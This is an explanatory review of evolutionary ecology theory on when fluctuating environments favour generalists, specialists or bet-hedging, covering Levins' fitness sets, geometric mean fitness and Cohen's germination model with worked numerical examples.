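# Generalist and specialist strategies in fluctuating environments: theory, evidence and what they suggest about trained agents

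## What are generalists and specialists, and what kinds of change do they face?

In evolutionary ecology, a generalist is an organism that performs acceptably across several environments. A specialist performs very well in one environment and poorly in others. Since the 1960s, ecologists have tried to work out which of the two a changing environment favours. Levins's *Evolution in Changing Environments* (1968) supplied much of the vocabulary they still use.

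Every natural environment changes. Darwin imagined one variety of wolf adapting to mountains and another to lowlands, as if each were a fixed setting, but Desmond points out in *Adapting to Environmental Heterogeneity* that "mountainous" is shorthand for a fluctuating pattern of altitude, vegetation, prey and competitors. If variation alone were enough to produce generalists, there should be hardly any specialists, yet there are plenty. Which strategy evolves must therefore depend on the pattern of the variation and on what an organism gives up by being good at several things.

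### Fitness and trade-offs

Fitness is the expected contribution of a type to the next generation in a given environment. Biologists usually count it in surviving offspring. *The Two Faces of Fitness* (Sober, 2001) calculates it by multiplying the probability that an egg reaches adulthood by the number of offspring an adult can expect. A trait that makes an animal robust but sterile therefore has a fitness of zero. "Expected" means the statistical average over many repetitions of the same life, so fitness can be a fraction such as 0.875 even though each animal has a whole number of offspring.

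An organism's phenotype is its form and behaviour, and its genotype is the set of inherited instructions that produce them. One genotype can produce more than one phenotype, but "generalist" on its own normally refers to a single fixed phenotype.

*Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* (Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom, 2008) models frogs that breed in temporary ponds. A tadpole that takes longer to metamorphose becomes a larger frog with higher fitness, but it dies if the pond dries up first. In the model, waiting longer raises fitness in both wet and dry years up to day 32. From day 32 to day 48, each further day raises fitness in wet years and lowers it in dry ones. This is a trade-off, meaning that a gain in one environment reduces performance in another. The tadpole that waits until day 48 is a wet-year specialist, and the one that leaves the water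 at about day 32 is suited to dry years.

A tadpole that metamorphoses somewhere in between may or may not be a competent generalist, depending on the trade-off between the two environments. The trade-off is weak if intermediate types still do fairly well in both, and strong if they do poorly in both. Levins' fitness set, a plot of every achievable phenotype by its fitness in each environment, shows whether the trade-off is weak or strong.

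### What differs between one kind of change and another

It matters a great deal whether individuals experience the same conditions. A year of drought affects every plant in a population at once, which Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues call population-level variation. Seeds that scatter at random over small patches of different habitat meet different conditions within the same year, which is individual-level variation. Many authors call these "temporal" and "spatial" variation, but the more general labels better emphasize whether the members of a generation succeed and fail together.

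Natural environments often vary both from place to place and from year to year. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, describe a landscape in which three quarters of the patches are dry in a dry year and one quarter in a wet year. The fitnesses of two plants of the same specialist type then have a correlation of 0.25. The correlation would be 1 if all patches were dry in a dry year and wet in a wet year. In a large population, it would be close to zero if the proportion of dry patches never changed.

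The speed of change relative to an organism's lifetime also matters. Gremer (2023) explains in *Looking to the past to understand the future* that annual plants in the Sonoran Desert grow under the same variable climate as long-lived shrubs and cacti but experience it on a different timescale. A run of wet and dry years spans several generations of an annual but falls within the life of a single cactus. Even a single species can be hard to assign to one timescale, because an annual plant grows for one season but its seeds may survive in the soil for decades.

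A third feature is predictability. A cue is a signal that carries information about the current or future environment, as day length does about temperature. Organisms can be well suited to the long-run frequency of drought without being able to tell whether next year will be dry. *Life history strategies in stochastic environments* makes this distinction explicit. A cue also has to arrive in time. Desmond's example is bryozoans, small colonial aquatic animals that build defences when predators are present. If predator numbers rise and fall faster than the defences can develop, the fluctuation is effectively noise to the bryozoan, because the predators will have left by the time the defences are ready.

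Finally, environments differ in how severe their worst state is. In a bad year, a specialist might still manage 60 per cent of its best output, or it might leave no offspring at all. Starrfelt and Kokko observe that a genotype that is unbeatable in wet years but always dies out in a drought cannot prevail in the long run. The arithmetic of growth, described below, shows why a single bad state matters so much.

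### "Fine-grained" and "coarse-grained"

Levins described the scale of change by its grain, a term that later authors use in incompatible ways. In Levins' usage, as Desmond summarises it, an environment is coarse-grained if its changes last longer than a generation or extend beyond the range over which an individual normally moves, so an individual typically meets one condition for its whole life. In a fine-grained environment the changes are shorter or smaller, so each individual passes through several conditions. Templeton and Rothman's *Evolution in fine-grained environments I. Environmental runs and the evolution of homeostasis* likewise deals with organisms that meet varied environments within their own lifetimes.

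For Starrfelt and Kokko, by contrast, an environment is coarse-grained when all individuals of a generation meet the same condition and fine-grained when they meet different ones. A seed might land in a dry patch and spend its whole life there while its sibling grows in a wet patch nearby. This environment is coarse-grained on Levins' definition, because neither plant experiences any change, but fine-grained on Starrfelt and Kokko's, because the two plants live in different conditions. *Life history strategies in stochastic environments* explicitly departs from both definitions. It separates spatial from temporal grain and uses spatial grain to mean the area of a uniform patch, which may hold one individual or many. A result about "fine-grained environments" under one of these definitions does not carry over to the others.

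### Why growth over generations multiplies

Within a lifetime, many gains and losses add up. A bird that catches little on Monday and a lot on Tuesday has the sum of the two. Haaland, Wright and colleagues (2018) stress in *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* that the effects multiply across generations, because offspring have offspring of their own.

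Suppose every individual of one type leaves two offspring in every generation, while those of another type leave three in one generation and one in the next. Both types have the same ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, of two offspring per generation. After two generations, however, a founder of the steady type has 2 × 2 = 4 descendants and a founder of the variable type has 3 × 1 = 3. The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of the fitness values over n generations, reflects this difference. It is 2 for the steady type and about 1.73 for the variable one.

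The gap between the two means can decide whether a population persists. Sober retells an example from the biologists Richard Lewontin and Dan Cohen, in which a population multiplies by 1.1 in a good year, with probability 0.9, and by 0.3 in a bad year, with probability 0.1. The arithmetic mean is

0.9 × 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 1.02,

which suggests growth of 2 per cent a year. A representative decade has nine good years and one bad one, so the geometric mean is

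(1.1⁹ × 0.3)^(1/10) ≈ 0.97.

The population shrinks by about 3 per cent a year and is virtually certain to die out, because it takes between twelve and thirteen good years to make up for one bad year and there are, on average, only nine good years for each bad one.

Both calculations are correct. Given a huge number of such populations, after a thousand years almost all would have disappeared, a very few would have become enormous, and the average size over all of them would have grown by 2 per cent a year. Sober also gives a starker example, in which a population of 10 either triples or goes extinct each year, with equal probability. After three years its expected size is 33.75, but the chance that it has gone extinct is seven in eight.

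The same calculation shows why the worst state matters so much. If the bad year in Lewontin and Cohen's example left 60 per cent of the population alive instead of 30, the arithmetic mean would rise only from 1.02 to 1.05, but the geometric mean would rise from 0.97 to about 1.035, and the population would grow. If a bad year left no survivors, the product of the yearly growth factors would be zero, however good the other years were.

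### What this means for a generalist

Starrfelt and Kokko apply the two means to specialists and generalists in an example taken from earlier work. An annual plant faces dry and wet years, which are equally frequent and affect the whole population. Fitness is relative, so a value of 1 might stand for 100 seeds.

| Type | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
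| Dry-year specialist | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.790 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.800 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |

The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean of the three and the highest geometric mean. Over many generations it will replace either specialist.

Suppose the same plants grow in a landscape where half the patches are wet and half are dry every year, with seeds landing at random and all plants competing for places in the next generation. Each year, wet-year specialists do well in the wet patches and badly in the dry ones. In a large population these differences average out, so the specialists achieve their arithmetic mean of 0.80 every year and beat the generalist's 0.785. The ranking reverses only because individuals no longer share the same conditions.

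The cancelling is incomplete in a small population. Sober gives an example with four individuals, two of which always leave two offspring while the other two leave either one or three. If the variable pair succeed or fail together, the steady type's expected share of the next generation rises from 0.50 to about 0.53. If they succeed or fail independently, it rises only to about 0.52, and this smaller advantage fades as the population grows.

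### How far to trust the geometric mean

The geometric mean is not a universal measure of fitness. In *Context Matters*, Takacs and Bourrat (2024) repeat their 2022 warning that some philosophers of biology had endorsed this measure without considering its problems. Counting offspring per generation works when generations do not overlap and all types reproduce on the same schedule, but many organisms, including humans, do not live like that. A demographer comparing two human populations counted at different intervals, for example, has to convert the raw multipliers into continuous growth rates first.

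Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, welcomed the scrutiny but rejected much of the reasoning. They replied that the geometric mean has an exact counterpart for overlapping generations, the long-run growth rate, which is the average of the logarithm of growth. Takacs and Bourrat answer that growth in their examples varied in a known, regular order, and that in such cases the measure they recommend is the same as the long-run growth rate. The two sides seem to disagree little about the mathematics.

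Autzen and Okasha also describe more consequential limits. The geometric mean predicts which type will eventually dominate a very large population that grows without restraint. In a small population, the probability that a rare type takes over can be a better guide. Before it dominates, the type with the higher long-run growth rate can also spend a long period at serious risk of being close to zero frequency. Autzen and Okasha conclude that no measure is correct for every model and every question.

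Recent simulations support this for survival. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, started populations at 100 individuals and held the geometric mean at 0.95 while varying how good the good years were and how often they came. More populations survived 100 generations when growth was more variable, even though the geometric mean was the same. All of these populations were heading for extinction, so presumably a lucky run of good years kept some going longer. The geometric mean is still a sound way to compare types in a large population over many generations, but it does not give the odds that a particular population will still exist at a particular date.

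### Four ways of coping

Organisms can respond to a changing environment in four main ways. A broad fixed phenotype performs acceptably in every condition the lineage meets. Bet-hedging lowers average fitness but also makes fitness vary less between generations, through either one safe phenotype or a mixture. Phenotypic plasticity lets one genotype produce different phenotypes in response to cues. Adaptive tracking is genetic change that follows the environment over generations.

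These strategies overlap. Gremer treats the generalist as typical of "conservative" bet-hedging, in which each individual takes less risk but has lower average fitness. One plant can also combine several responses. In desert annuals, some of a plant's seeds germinate when good rains come, which is plasticity, while others stay dormant, which hedges against a later drought.

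## When does theory favour one broad type over a specialist?

Levins introduced a graphical method for answering this question in 1962 and developed it in *Evolution in Changing Environments*. The method requires knowing both how well each possible phenotype would do in each environment and how results from different environments combine into long-run growth. As with the annual plants above, which strategy wins depends on whether individuals share the same conditions. The same pattern of variation can also favour a generalist in one species and a specialist in another.

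### Levins' method

In the simplest case there are two environments, and each phenotype in the fitness set is a point with its fitness in environment 1 (w₁) on the horizontal axis and in environment 2 (w₂) on the vertical. Most phenotypes can never be optimal, because some other phenotype does better in both environments. The remaining candidates lie along the set's outer edge, where higher fitness in one environment means lower fitness in the other.

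The adaptive function turns each pair of fitness values into a single growth rate. Let p be the frequency of environment 1. If individuals of the same generation meet different conditions, the growth rate is the arithmetic mean:

p × w₁ + (1 − p) × w₂

If the whole generation meets the same condition, which changes from one generation to the next, the growth rate is the geometric mean:

w₁^p × w₂^(1 − p)

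Further environments simply add terms to the sum or factors to the product.

A contour of the adaptive function joins points with the same growth rate. The contours of the arithmetic mean are parallel straight lines, which become steeper as environment 1 becomes more common. The contours of the geometric mean are curves that bow towards the origin and never reach either axis, because the geometric mean is zero there.

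The last step is to lay the contours over the fitness set and find the highest one that touches it. The phenotype where they touch has the highest growth rate the organism can achieve.

### A worked example

Suppose that the outer edge of the fitness set follows the curve

w₁^a + w₂^a = 1.

One specialist is at (1, 0) and the other at (0, 1). The number a determines the strength of the trade-off. At a = 1, the edge is a straight line between the two specialists. The edge curves outwards when a is above 1, making the trade-off weak, and inwards towards the origin when a is below 1, making it strong. Let the two environments be equally common.

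At a = 2 the edge is a quarter circle, and a generalist that does equally well in both environments has a fitness of 0.71 in each, which makes its arithmetic and geometric means both 0.71. A specialist has an arithmetic mean of 0.5 and a geometric mean of zero, so the generalist does better under either kind of variation.

At a = 1/2, the same generalist achieves only 0.25 in each environment. The specialist's arithmetic mean is still 0.5, twice the generalist's, but its geometric mean remains zero.

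A population can also contain both specialists. If it is split evenly between them, its average fitness is 0.5 in either environment, which puts it halfway along the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Levins' extended fitness set includes all such mixtures as well as the single phenotypes. With a weak trade-off, the mixtures add no new combinations of fitness, because the line between the specialists lies inside the quarter circle. With a strong trade-off, the edge of the set of single phenotypes curves inward and the line lies outside it, so a mixture can achieve combinations that no single phenotype can.

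| Trade-off | Who meets the same conditions? | Generalist | One specialist | Even mixture | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak (a = 2) | Individuals differ | 0.71 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Generalist |
| Weak (a = 2) | Whole generation | 0.71 | 0 | 0.50 | Generalist |
| Strong (a = 1/2) | Individuals differ | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | Specialist or mixture |
| Strong (a = 1/2) | Whole generation | 0.25 | 0 | 0.50 | Mixture |

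The tie in the third row holds only when the environments are equally common. If environment 1 makes up 80 per cent of the total, its specialist has an arithmetic mean of 0.8, while the even mixture's mean stays at 0.5.

For the weak trade-off, the table shows the same winner in both rows, but the winners differ when the environments are unequally frequent. With a = 2 and environment 1 at 80 per cent, the arithmetic mean is highest at (0.97, 0.24), a phenotype that has given up most of its ability in the rarer environment for a small gain in the common one. The geometric mean is highest at (0.89, 0.45), a broader type. For any weak trade-off of this form, the best phenotype's fitness in environment 1, divided by its fitness in environment 2, is (p/(1 − p))^(1/(a − 1)) for the arithmetic mean and (p/(1 − p))^(1/a) for the geometric mean, which gives ratios of 4 and 2 in this example. Variation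 that affects a whole generation therefore favours more breadth than variation between individuals, even where neither favours an extreme specialist.

The zeros in the table make specialists look worse than many real specialists are. Suppose that every phenotype has a fitness of at least 0.3 in every environment, and that the strong trade-off applies only to the remaining 0.7. A specialist then has a fitness of 1 in one environment and 0.3 in the other, with a geometric mean of 0.55, while the generalist has 0.475 in both. The specialist beats the generalist even though every individual in a generation experiences the same environment, and the even mixture, at 0.65, beats them both. A single broad type can therefore have no advantage when the bad environment is poor but not fatal.

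### "Convex" sets and weak trade-offs

Levins' terms for these shapes often cause confusion. A set is convex if a straight line between any two of its points stays inside the set. The filled quarter circle at a = 2 is convex, so in Levins' language a convex fitness set means a weak trade-off and a concave one means a strong trade-off. Mathematicians who describe the edge as a function call the quarter circle's curve concave, which is the opposite of Levins' usage, as Kisdi (2001) points out in *Long-term adaptive diversity in Levene-type models*. One paper may therefore report a generalist on a "concave trade-off" and another a generalist on a "convex fitness set" when both describe the same result.

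Levins (1966), in *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, explains that whether a trade-off is weak or strong depends on how different the environments are compared with what one individual can tolerate. Kisdi's paper quantifies this. Suppose each of two environments has its own best phenotype, and fitness falls away from it along a bell-shaped curve with standard deviation σ. The trade-off is weak as long as the two best phenotypes are less than 2σ apart. Beyond that distance, the middle of the trade-off curve starts to curve inward.

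When the optima of the two environments are 1.5σ apart, a phenotype halfway between them has a fitness of 0.75 in both environments, while a specialist has an arithmetic mean fitness of 0.66. If only the distance changes, to 2.5σ, the halfway type's fitness falls to 0.46, below the specialist's arithmetic mean of 0.52. The halfway type still has the higher geometric mean at that distance, at 0.46 against 0.21.

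### Tolerance along a gradient

Many conditions, such as temperature and acidity, vary continuously rather than falling into two types. Levins modelled this case in 1966 by assuming that an organism has a fixed total amount of fitness to distribute over all the conditions it might meet. The best strategy is to put everything into the most common condition if every individual samples many small patches within its life. If conditions change from one generation to the next, it is better to divide fitness in proportion to how often each condition occurs.

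With two environments, this is the worked example at a = 1. If they occur 80 and 20 per cent of the time, the best division is 0.8 and 0.2, and the population multiplies by about 0.61 per generation, compared with 1 if the environment never changed. If each occurs half the time, the population multiplies by 0.5. In general, the logarithm of growth falls by exactly the environment's entropy, the measure of uncertainty used in information theory. When conditions are spread more evenly, the best profile is flatter and its growth is lower.

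Lynch and Gabriel (1987), in *Environmental Tolerance*, developed a more realistic version for asexual organisms. A genotype's tolerance curve plots its fitness against the condition of the environment. In their model the curve is bell-shaped, and both its breadth (measured by its standard deviation) and the condition at which fitness peaks can evolve. They assume that the area under the curve is constant, so a genotype that doubles its breadth halves its peak fitness.

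Lynch and Gabriel then compared three kinds of variation. The first, variation between places, is not enough to favour breadth. Fitness averages over places, and the narrowest curve centred on the typical condition always has the highest average. Variation between places does, however, reduce the specialist's advantage. For example, if two genotypes have the same optimum and one has a curve twice as broad as the other, the narrow type is twice as fit in a uniform environment at that optimum. If conditions differ between places with a standard deviation equal to the broader curve's breadth, the narrow type is only 1.26 times as fit.

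Changes over time within a lifetime do favour breadth, because Lynch and Gabriel multiply fitness over successive periods, as one would multiply daily chances of survival. If V is the square of the breadth, V_w the variance over time within a life and V_s the variance between places, the best curve satisfies

V² = V_w × (V + V_s).

When conditions do not differ between places, this reduces to V = V_w, so the ideal breadth equals the standard deviation of the conditions. Being too narrow reduces growth more than being too broad by the same factor. A curve half as broad as the ideal yields 45 per cent of the best achievable growth factor per period, and one twice as broad yields 73 per cent.

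Changes between generations have the same effect as changes within them if all places are alike, but not if places differ. When the only change over time is between generations, with variance V_b, Lynch and Gabriel's formula gives V = V_b − V_s, if V_b is greater than V_s.

Suppose temperature varies with a standard deviation of 5 degrees over time and 3 degrees between places. If the changes over time happen between generations, the ideal breadth is 4 degrees, less than the 5 that would be best in a uniform landscape. Some places remain mild even in an extreme year, and the lineage survives there without being broad. If the same changes happen within each lifetime, the ideal breadth rises to about 5.7 degrees, because every individual must get through the full range of changes wherever it lives, and differences between places reduce the benefit of a high, narrow peak.

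### Adding or multiplying within a lifetime

Lynch and Gabriel's result for change within a lifetime depends heavily on multiplying fitness over time, which favours generalists. *Shifts in the relative fitness contributions of fecundity and survival* (Buckley, Schoville and Williams, 2021) contrasts this with Gilchrist's competing 1995 model of temperature tolerance, which adds up performance over a lifetime and so favours specialists. It favours generalists mainly when conditions vary more between generations than within them.

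The worked example shows why the two models give different answers. Suppose an insect meets equal numbers of warm and cool days, with a strong trade-off (a = 1/2) between performance on each. If w is the number of eggs it lays in a day, as a share of the maximum, a warm specialist averages 0.5 and a generalist 0.25. The specialist lays no eggs on cool days but makes up for it on warm ones. But if w is the chance of surviving the day, the specialist dies on its first cool day, however well it survives warm ones.

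Buckley and colleagues describe egg production as mostly a cumulative response to conditions over time, and survival as often dependent on brief extremes. Animals can also generally survive over a wider range of temperatures than they can reproduce in. Gilchrist's model applies to a cool spell that only interrupts egg-laying, while Lynch and Gabriel's applies to a frost that kills. Breadth is therefore hard to predict from a temperature record without knowing how the temperatures affect the animal.

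One broad pattern fits the theory. Amarasekare and Johnson (2017) note that ectotherms, animals whose body temperature depends on their surroundings, tend to have broader thermal responses at higher latitudes. The standard explanation is that they face larger seasonal fluctuations there. This is a fairly weak test, because the same seasons fall within the life of a long-lived reptile but between the generations of a fast-breeding insect, and the two models disagree about what should happen when conditions fluctuate within a lifetime.

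These models also assume that an organism's performance at a given temperature does not depend on how recently it arrived there. Jacob, Dupont and colleagues (2024), in *Phenotypic plasticity and the effects of thermal fluctuations on specialists and generalists*, tested how well tolerance curves predict performance when temperature keeps changing. They measured the growth of 15 strains of the single-celled *Tetrahymena thermophila* at constant temperatures, then switched each strain between 19 and 31 °C, with a full cycle lasting 1 to 12 hours depending on the treatment. A generation takes roughly three to eight hours.

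Fluctuation reduced growth overall, but the more specialised strains did relatively better under fast changes and the generalists did relatively better under slow ones. The generalist strains also changed their cell size more in response to temperature. In Jacob and colleagues' mathematical model, a delay in such adjustment is enough to make breadth useful only under slow change. A broad curve measured at constant temperatures may therefore overstate how broad the organism is in practice. This does not apply to a generalist with a truly fixed phenotype, because it has nothing to adjust.

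### When success depends on the competition

Levins' contours stay fixed while the population evolves, which is reasonable if a phenotype's growth rate depends only on the environment. Often, growth rate also depends on how crowded the population is and which other types are present. In that case, the best phenotype can change as the population approaches it.

Kisdi's paper analyses a simple case, which goes back to a 1953 model by Levene. Plants grow in two habitats, and each habitat has a fixed number of places for survivors. Seedlings compete only with others in the same habitat, and the survivors' seeds then scatter over both. A habitat supplies the same share of the next generation however well or badly its seedlings are suited to it. Levins' arithmetic mean assumes, by contrast, that a habitat full of well-adapted plants contributes more. Under local competition, what matters for a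 rare newcomer is its fitness relative to the residents in each habitat. If c is the share of places in habitat 1, the newcomer multiplies by

c × (newcomer's w₁ / residents' w₁) + (1 − c) × (newcomer's w₂ / residents' w₂).

Under the strong trade-off, suppose the two habitats are equal and the population consists of generalists with a fitness of 0.25 in both. A rare specialist has four times their fitness in one habitat and none in the other, so its numbers double in the first generation (½ × 4 + 0 = 2). Once both specialists are established in equal numbers, the average fitness in each habitat is 0.5, because half of the seedlings that arrive are the wrong type. A rare generalist's numbers then halve each generation until it disappears. Under the weak trade-off, a rare specialist among generalists multiplies by about 0.71 each generation, so it fails to spread.

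Under the strong trade-off, if mutations are small, a population that starts as a specialist first evolves towards the generalist, because any type slightly better in the neglected habitat faces poorly adapted competitors there. Once the population is generalist, more specialised types on either side can invade, and the population splits in two. Biologists call a strategy where this happens an evolutionary branching point.

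Local competition can also favour breadth when the trade-off is weak. With a = 2 and 80 per cent of the places in habitat 1, the population settles at (0.89, 0.45) rather than at Levins' arithmetic optimum of (0.97, 0.24). This is the same phenotype that maximises the geometric mean, even though every year in the model is the same. Moderate breadth in a species is therefore poor evidence, on its own, that its ancestors lived through fluctuating conditions.

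*Adaptive Walks on Changing Landscapes* (Rueffler, Van Dooren and Metz, 2004) extends Levins' graph to cover this kind of dependence in general. It keeps the trade-off curve but replaces the fixed contours with a boundary that depends on the current residents. Mutants on one side of the boundary would increase when rare, and those on the other side would die out. The boundary moves each time a mutant takes over. Evolution stops, at least for a while, where the boundary just touches the trade-off curve.

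With fixed contours, a population climbs to a peak or moves away from a trough. With moving boundaries, it can also evolve towards a point that is a trough once it gets there, as happens at a branching point. There can also be peaks that no population approaches, although one that started there would stay. Splitting requires a strong trade-off if the boundaries are straight lines, as in the worked example, but not necessarily if they are curved. Rueffler and colleagues cite a 2004 model by Egas, Dieckmann and Sabelis, with two patches and random fluctuations, in which populations split under weak trade-offs as well as strong ones. In some cases the result was a pair of coexisting generalists, which the four-row table does not include.

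Movement between habitats also affects the result. Brown and Pavlovic (1992), in *Evolution in heterogeneous environments*, combined Levins' fitness sets with game theory and varied the scale of the habitats relative to the movement of the organisms. When organisms mix widely, the stable outcome is a single generalist species. As habitats become larger or migration rarer, this species gives way to several, each increasingly specialised on its own habitat. The switch may come while migration is still frequent or only when it has almost stopped, depending on the organisms' ecology. A barrier that cuts migration could therefore turn one generalist into two specialists without any change in the habitats or the trade-off.

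The trade-off may also change over time. Rueffler and colleagues point out that selection favours any mutation that improves fitness in both environments, and these mutations weaken the trade-off. A strong trade-off can persist only if the organism's physiology or development prevents such mutations. Generalists may therefore have a long-run advantage that Levins' graph leaves out, though its size depends on how often these mutations arise.

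### Whether selection reaches the optimum

Levins' method finds the phenotype or mixture with the highest growth rate, but evolution may not reach it. Levins said so in 1966, and expected only that populations would differ from each other in the same direction as their optima do.

A population's starting point can prevent it from evolving the best phenotype. Under the strong trade-off, with environment 1 at a frequency of 80 per cent and individuals meeting different conditions, the specialist on environment 1 has an arithmetic mean of 0.8 and the specialist on environment 2 has a mean of 0.2. The worst phenotype lies between them at (0.04, 0.64), with a mean of 0.16. A population that starts between this low point and the specialist on environment 2, and changes in small steps, will end up specialising on environment 2, even though it is rarer, because it would have to pass through worse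 phenotypes to reach the other specialist, whose mean is four times as high.

Inheritance can also prevent a population from consisting only of generalists. Levins considered a gene with two variants, where individuals with two copies of the same variant are specialists. If the ideal generalist carries one copy of each, then on average half of the offspring of two generalists will be specialists, however well the generalists do.

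The mixture in the last row of the table raises the most serious difficulty. Levins initially suggested that a population might contain several types because this helps it cope with uncertainty. Donaldson-Matasci and colleagues explain that this idea needs care because natural selection also acts within the population and changes the proportions of the types, and this generally does not maximise the population's geometric mean.

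If the two specialists in the example are different genotypes, the first generation in environment 1 eliminates every specialist on environment 2. The next time environment 2 occurs, its first generation eliminates the remaining specialists on environment 1. The population's growth factor of 0.5 per generation therefore lasts only until the environment changes. The population can maintain that factor only if both types reappear in every generation, which is possible if a single genotype produces offspring of both types.

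## When is it better to spread bets, and do organisms do it?

In diversified bet-hedging, a single genotype produces both kinds of specialist, so some of its offspring suit whichever conditions come. Each individual develops into one type or the other at random, not necessarily with equal odds, and those that are wrong for the year do badly. Conservative bet-hedging relies on one safe phenotype instead. Both strategies are mainly useful where organisms lack a reliable and timely cue, because a cue would let them match the conditions without producing so many poorly suited offspring.

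### Conservative and diversified hedging

Starrfelt and Kokko count a strategy as bet-hedging only if it lowers both the variance and the arithmetic mean of fitness, which rules out some apparent cases. In one study of frogs, for example, females that spawned in several nests had more offspring on average, which is enough to explain the behaviour without bet-hedging. *The foundations of bet hedging* (2024) identifies problems with the standard definition and proposes a finer classification of responses to unpredictable change.

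For spreading bets to help, relatives must also share the risk. Suppose a mother lays two eggs, and each nest has an even chance of flooding. If she puts both eggs in one nest, either both young survive or neither does. If she uses two nests, she has a one-in-four chance of losing both, a one-in-four chance of keeping both and an even chance of keeping one. Both strategies average one survivor, but using two nests reduces the variance. If nests flood independently, though, the differences between mothers average out in a large population, as they did for plants in scattered patches, and even a small drawback to building a second nest outweighs the benefit. Spreading eggs between high and low ground makes more sense if a wet year floods all the low nests at once.

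Starrfelt and Kokko's rainfall example, which supplied the dry-year specialist, wet-year specialist and generalist in the first table above, also has a fourth genotype. It turns 44 per cent of its offspring into dry-year specialists and 56 per cent into wet-year specialists. Its average fitness is

0.44 × 1 + 0.56 × 0.60 = 0.776 in a dry year, and

0.44 × 0.58 + 0.56 × 1 = 0.815 in a wet year.

The geometric mean of these is 0.795, compared with 0.785 for the generalist, so the mixed genotype would replace all three of the others.

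To show where the advantage comes from, Starrfelt and Kokko split the variance of a genotype's yearly average into two factors. One is σ², the variance in fitness that a single individual faces. The other is ρ, the correlation between the fitnesses of two individuals of the same genotype in the same year. If μ is the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean is approximately

μ − ρσ²/(2μ).

A genotype can therefore raise its geometric mean by reducing either σ² or ρ. Their formulas give these values for the example:

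| Type | Mean μ | Individual variance σ² | Correlation ρ | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 0.790 | 0.044 | 1 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.800 | 0.040 | 1 | 0.775 |
| Generalist | 0.785 | 0 | – | 0.785 |
| Mixed genotype | 0.796 | 0.042 | 0.009 | 0.795 |

A generalist has the same fitness whatever the weather. The fitness of an individual with the mixed genotype varies about as much as a specialist's, but it is almost uncorrelated with the fitness of its relatives.

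Starrfelt and Kokko call the division between conservative and diversified hedging a false dichotomy because one genotype can reduce both individual variance and correlation. The mixed genotype has a much lower correlation than the dry-year specialist and a slightly lower individual variance. Its individual variance is slightly higher than the wet-year specialist's, so its advantage over that specialist comes entirely from its lower correlation. A genotype that produced two moderately tolerant types instead of two extreme ones would fall somewhere between purely conservative and purely diversified hedging.

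Separate dry-year and wet-year genotypes could not maintain this mixture. Starrfelt and Kokko calculate that the dry-year type's expected share would rise from one generation to the next when it was below 44 per cent and fall when it was above. Despite this pull towards a balance, the wet-year type eventually takes over in a very large population because its geometric mean fitness is higher.

Haaland and colleagues object that neither Starrfelt and Kokko nor later authors explain how an organism would combine the two kinds of hedging. In the two-environment models they discuss, the generalist never does better than the genotype that mixes specialists. That result depends on how fit the generalist is. In the rainfall example, a generalist with a fitness of 0.797 in both kinds of year would beat the mixture, even though its arithmetic mean fitness would still be below the wet-year specialist's.

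Haaland and colleagues use their own model to show how the two can coexist. In it, a trait varies continuously and its fitness curve is steeper on one side than the other. A bird that breeds a little too late has less competitive young, while one that breeds too early may miss the food peak and lose the whole brood. If the date is at all uncertain, the bird does best on average by aiming somewhat late. They call this insurance. It is not bet-hedging, because it maximises the arithmetic mean.

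When the curve also moves from one generation to the next, the geometric mean is highest at a still later date, and this extra delay is conservative bet-hedging. The more a genotype randomly varies its offspring's dates, the smaller the extra delay. Breeding later than the apparent optimum therefore does not show that birds are hedging, because insurance alone would produce a delay.

Random variation among offspring is worthwhile only if the environment fluctuates enough. For a symmetrical, bell-shaped fitness curve with standard deviation ω, the optimum must vary between generations with a standard deviation greater than ω. The best variance among offspring is then the variance of the optimum minus ω². If the best breeding date varies with a standard deviation of 5 days and ω is 3 days, a genotype's offspring should vary with a standard deviation of 4 days. If the best date has a standard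 deviation of only 2 days, they should all breed on the same date. Kisdi's threshold for a strong trade-off has the same basis, since two equally common optima 2σ apart have a standard deviation of σ.

Scheiner's simulations in *Bet-hedging as a complex interaction among developmental instability, environmental heterogeneity, dispersal* (2014) confirmed that variation over time must pass a threshold before it selects for much random variation among offspring. Spatial variation alone selected for a similar amount of randomness, and the two together selected for substantially more than either alone. This complicates the view that differences between places do little to favour hedging. The response to spatial variation was greatest when selection acted before dispersal and migrants could reach any site, not just a neighbouring one. Starrfelt and Kokko's argument assumes that all individuals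 compete in one well-mixed population, which may account for the difference.

### Cohen's seeds

Dan Cohen's 1966 model of seed germination is the standard example of diversified hedging. Each year, a seed either germinates or stays dormant. Good years occur with probability p, and a seed that germinates in a good year yields Y new seeds. Seeds that germinate in a bad year die without reproducing. A dormant seed survives either kind of year with probability s. If a genotype makes a fraction g of its seeds germinate, its seed population multiplies by

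gY + (1 − g)s in a good year, and

(1 − g)s in a bad year.

The long-run growth rate is the average of the logarithms:

r = p ln[gY + (1 − g)s] + (1 − p) ln[(1 − g)s]

Raising g slightly increases growth in good years and reduces it in bad ones. At the best value of g these two effects cancel, so that

p(Y − s) / [gY + (1 − g)s] = (1 − p) / (1 − g).

Solving for g gives

g = (pY − s) / (Y − s).

Suppose that 60 per cent of years are good, a successful plant yields 10 seeds and a dormant seed has an 80 per cent chance of surviving the year. The best fraction is then (6 − 0.8)/(10 − 0.8), or about 0.57. The table compares it with some alternatives.

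| Share germinating | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.30 | 3.56 | 0.56 | 2.36 | 1.70 |
| 0.57 | 6.00 | 0.35 | 3.74 | 1.92 |
| 0.90 | 9.08 | 0.08 | 5.48 | 1.37 |
| 1 | 10.00 | 0 | 6.00 | 0 |

A lineage whose seeds all germinate has the highest arithmetic mean, 6.00, but dies out in the first bad year. Holding back 43 per cent of the seeds lowers the mean to 3.74 but lets the population nearly double each year over the long run.

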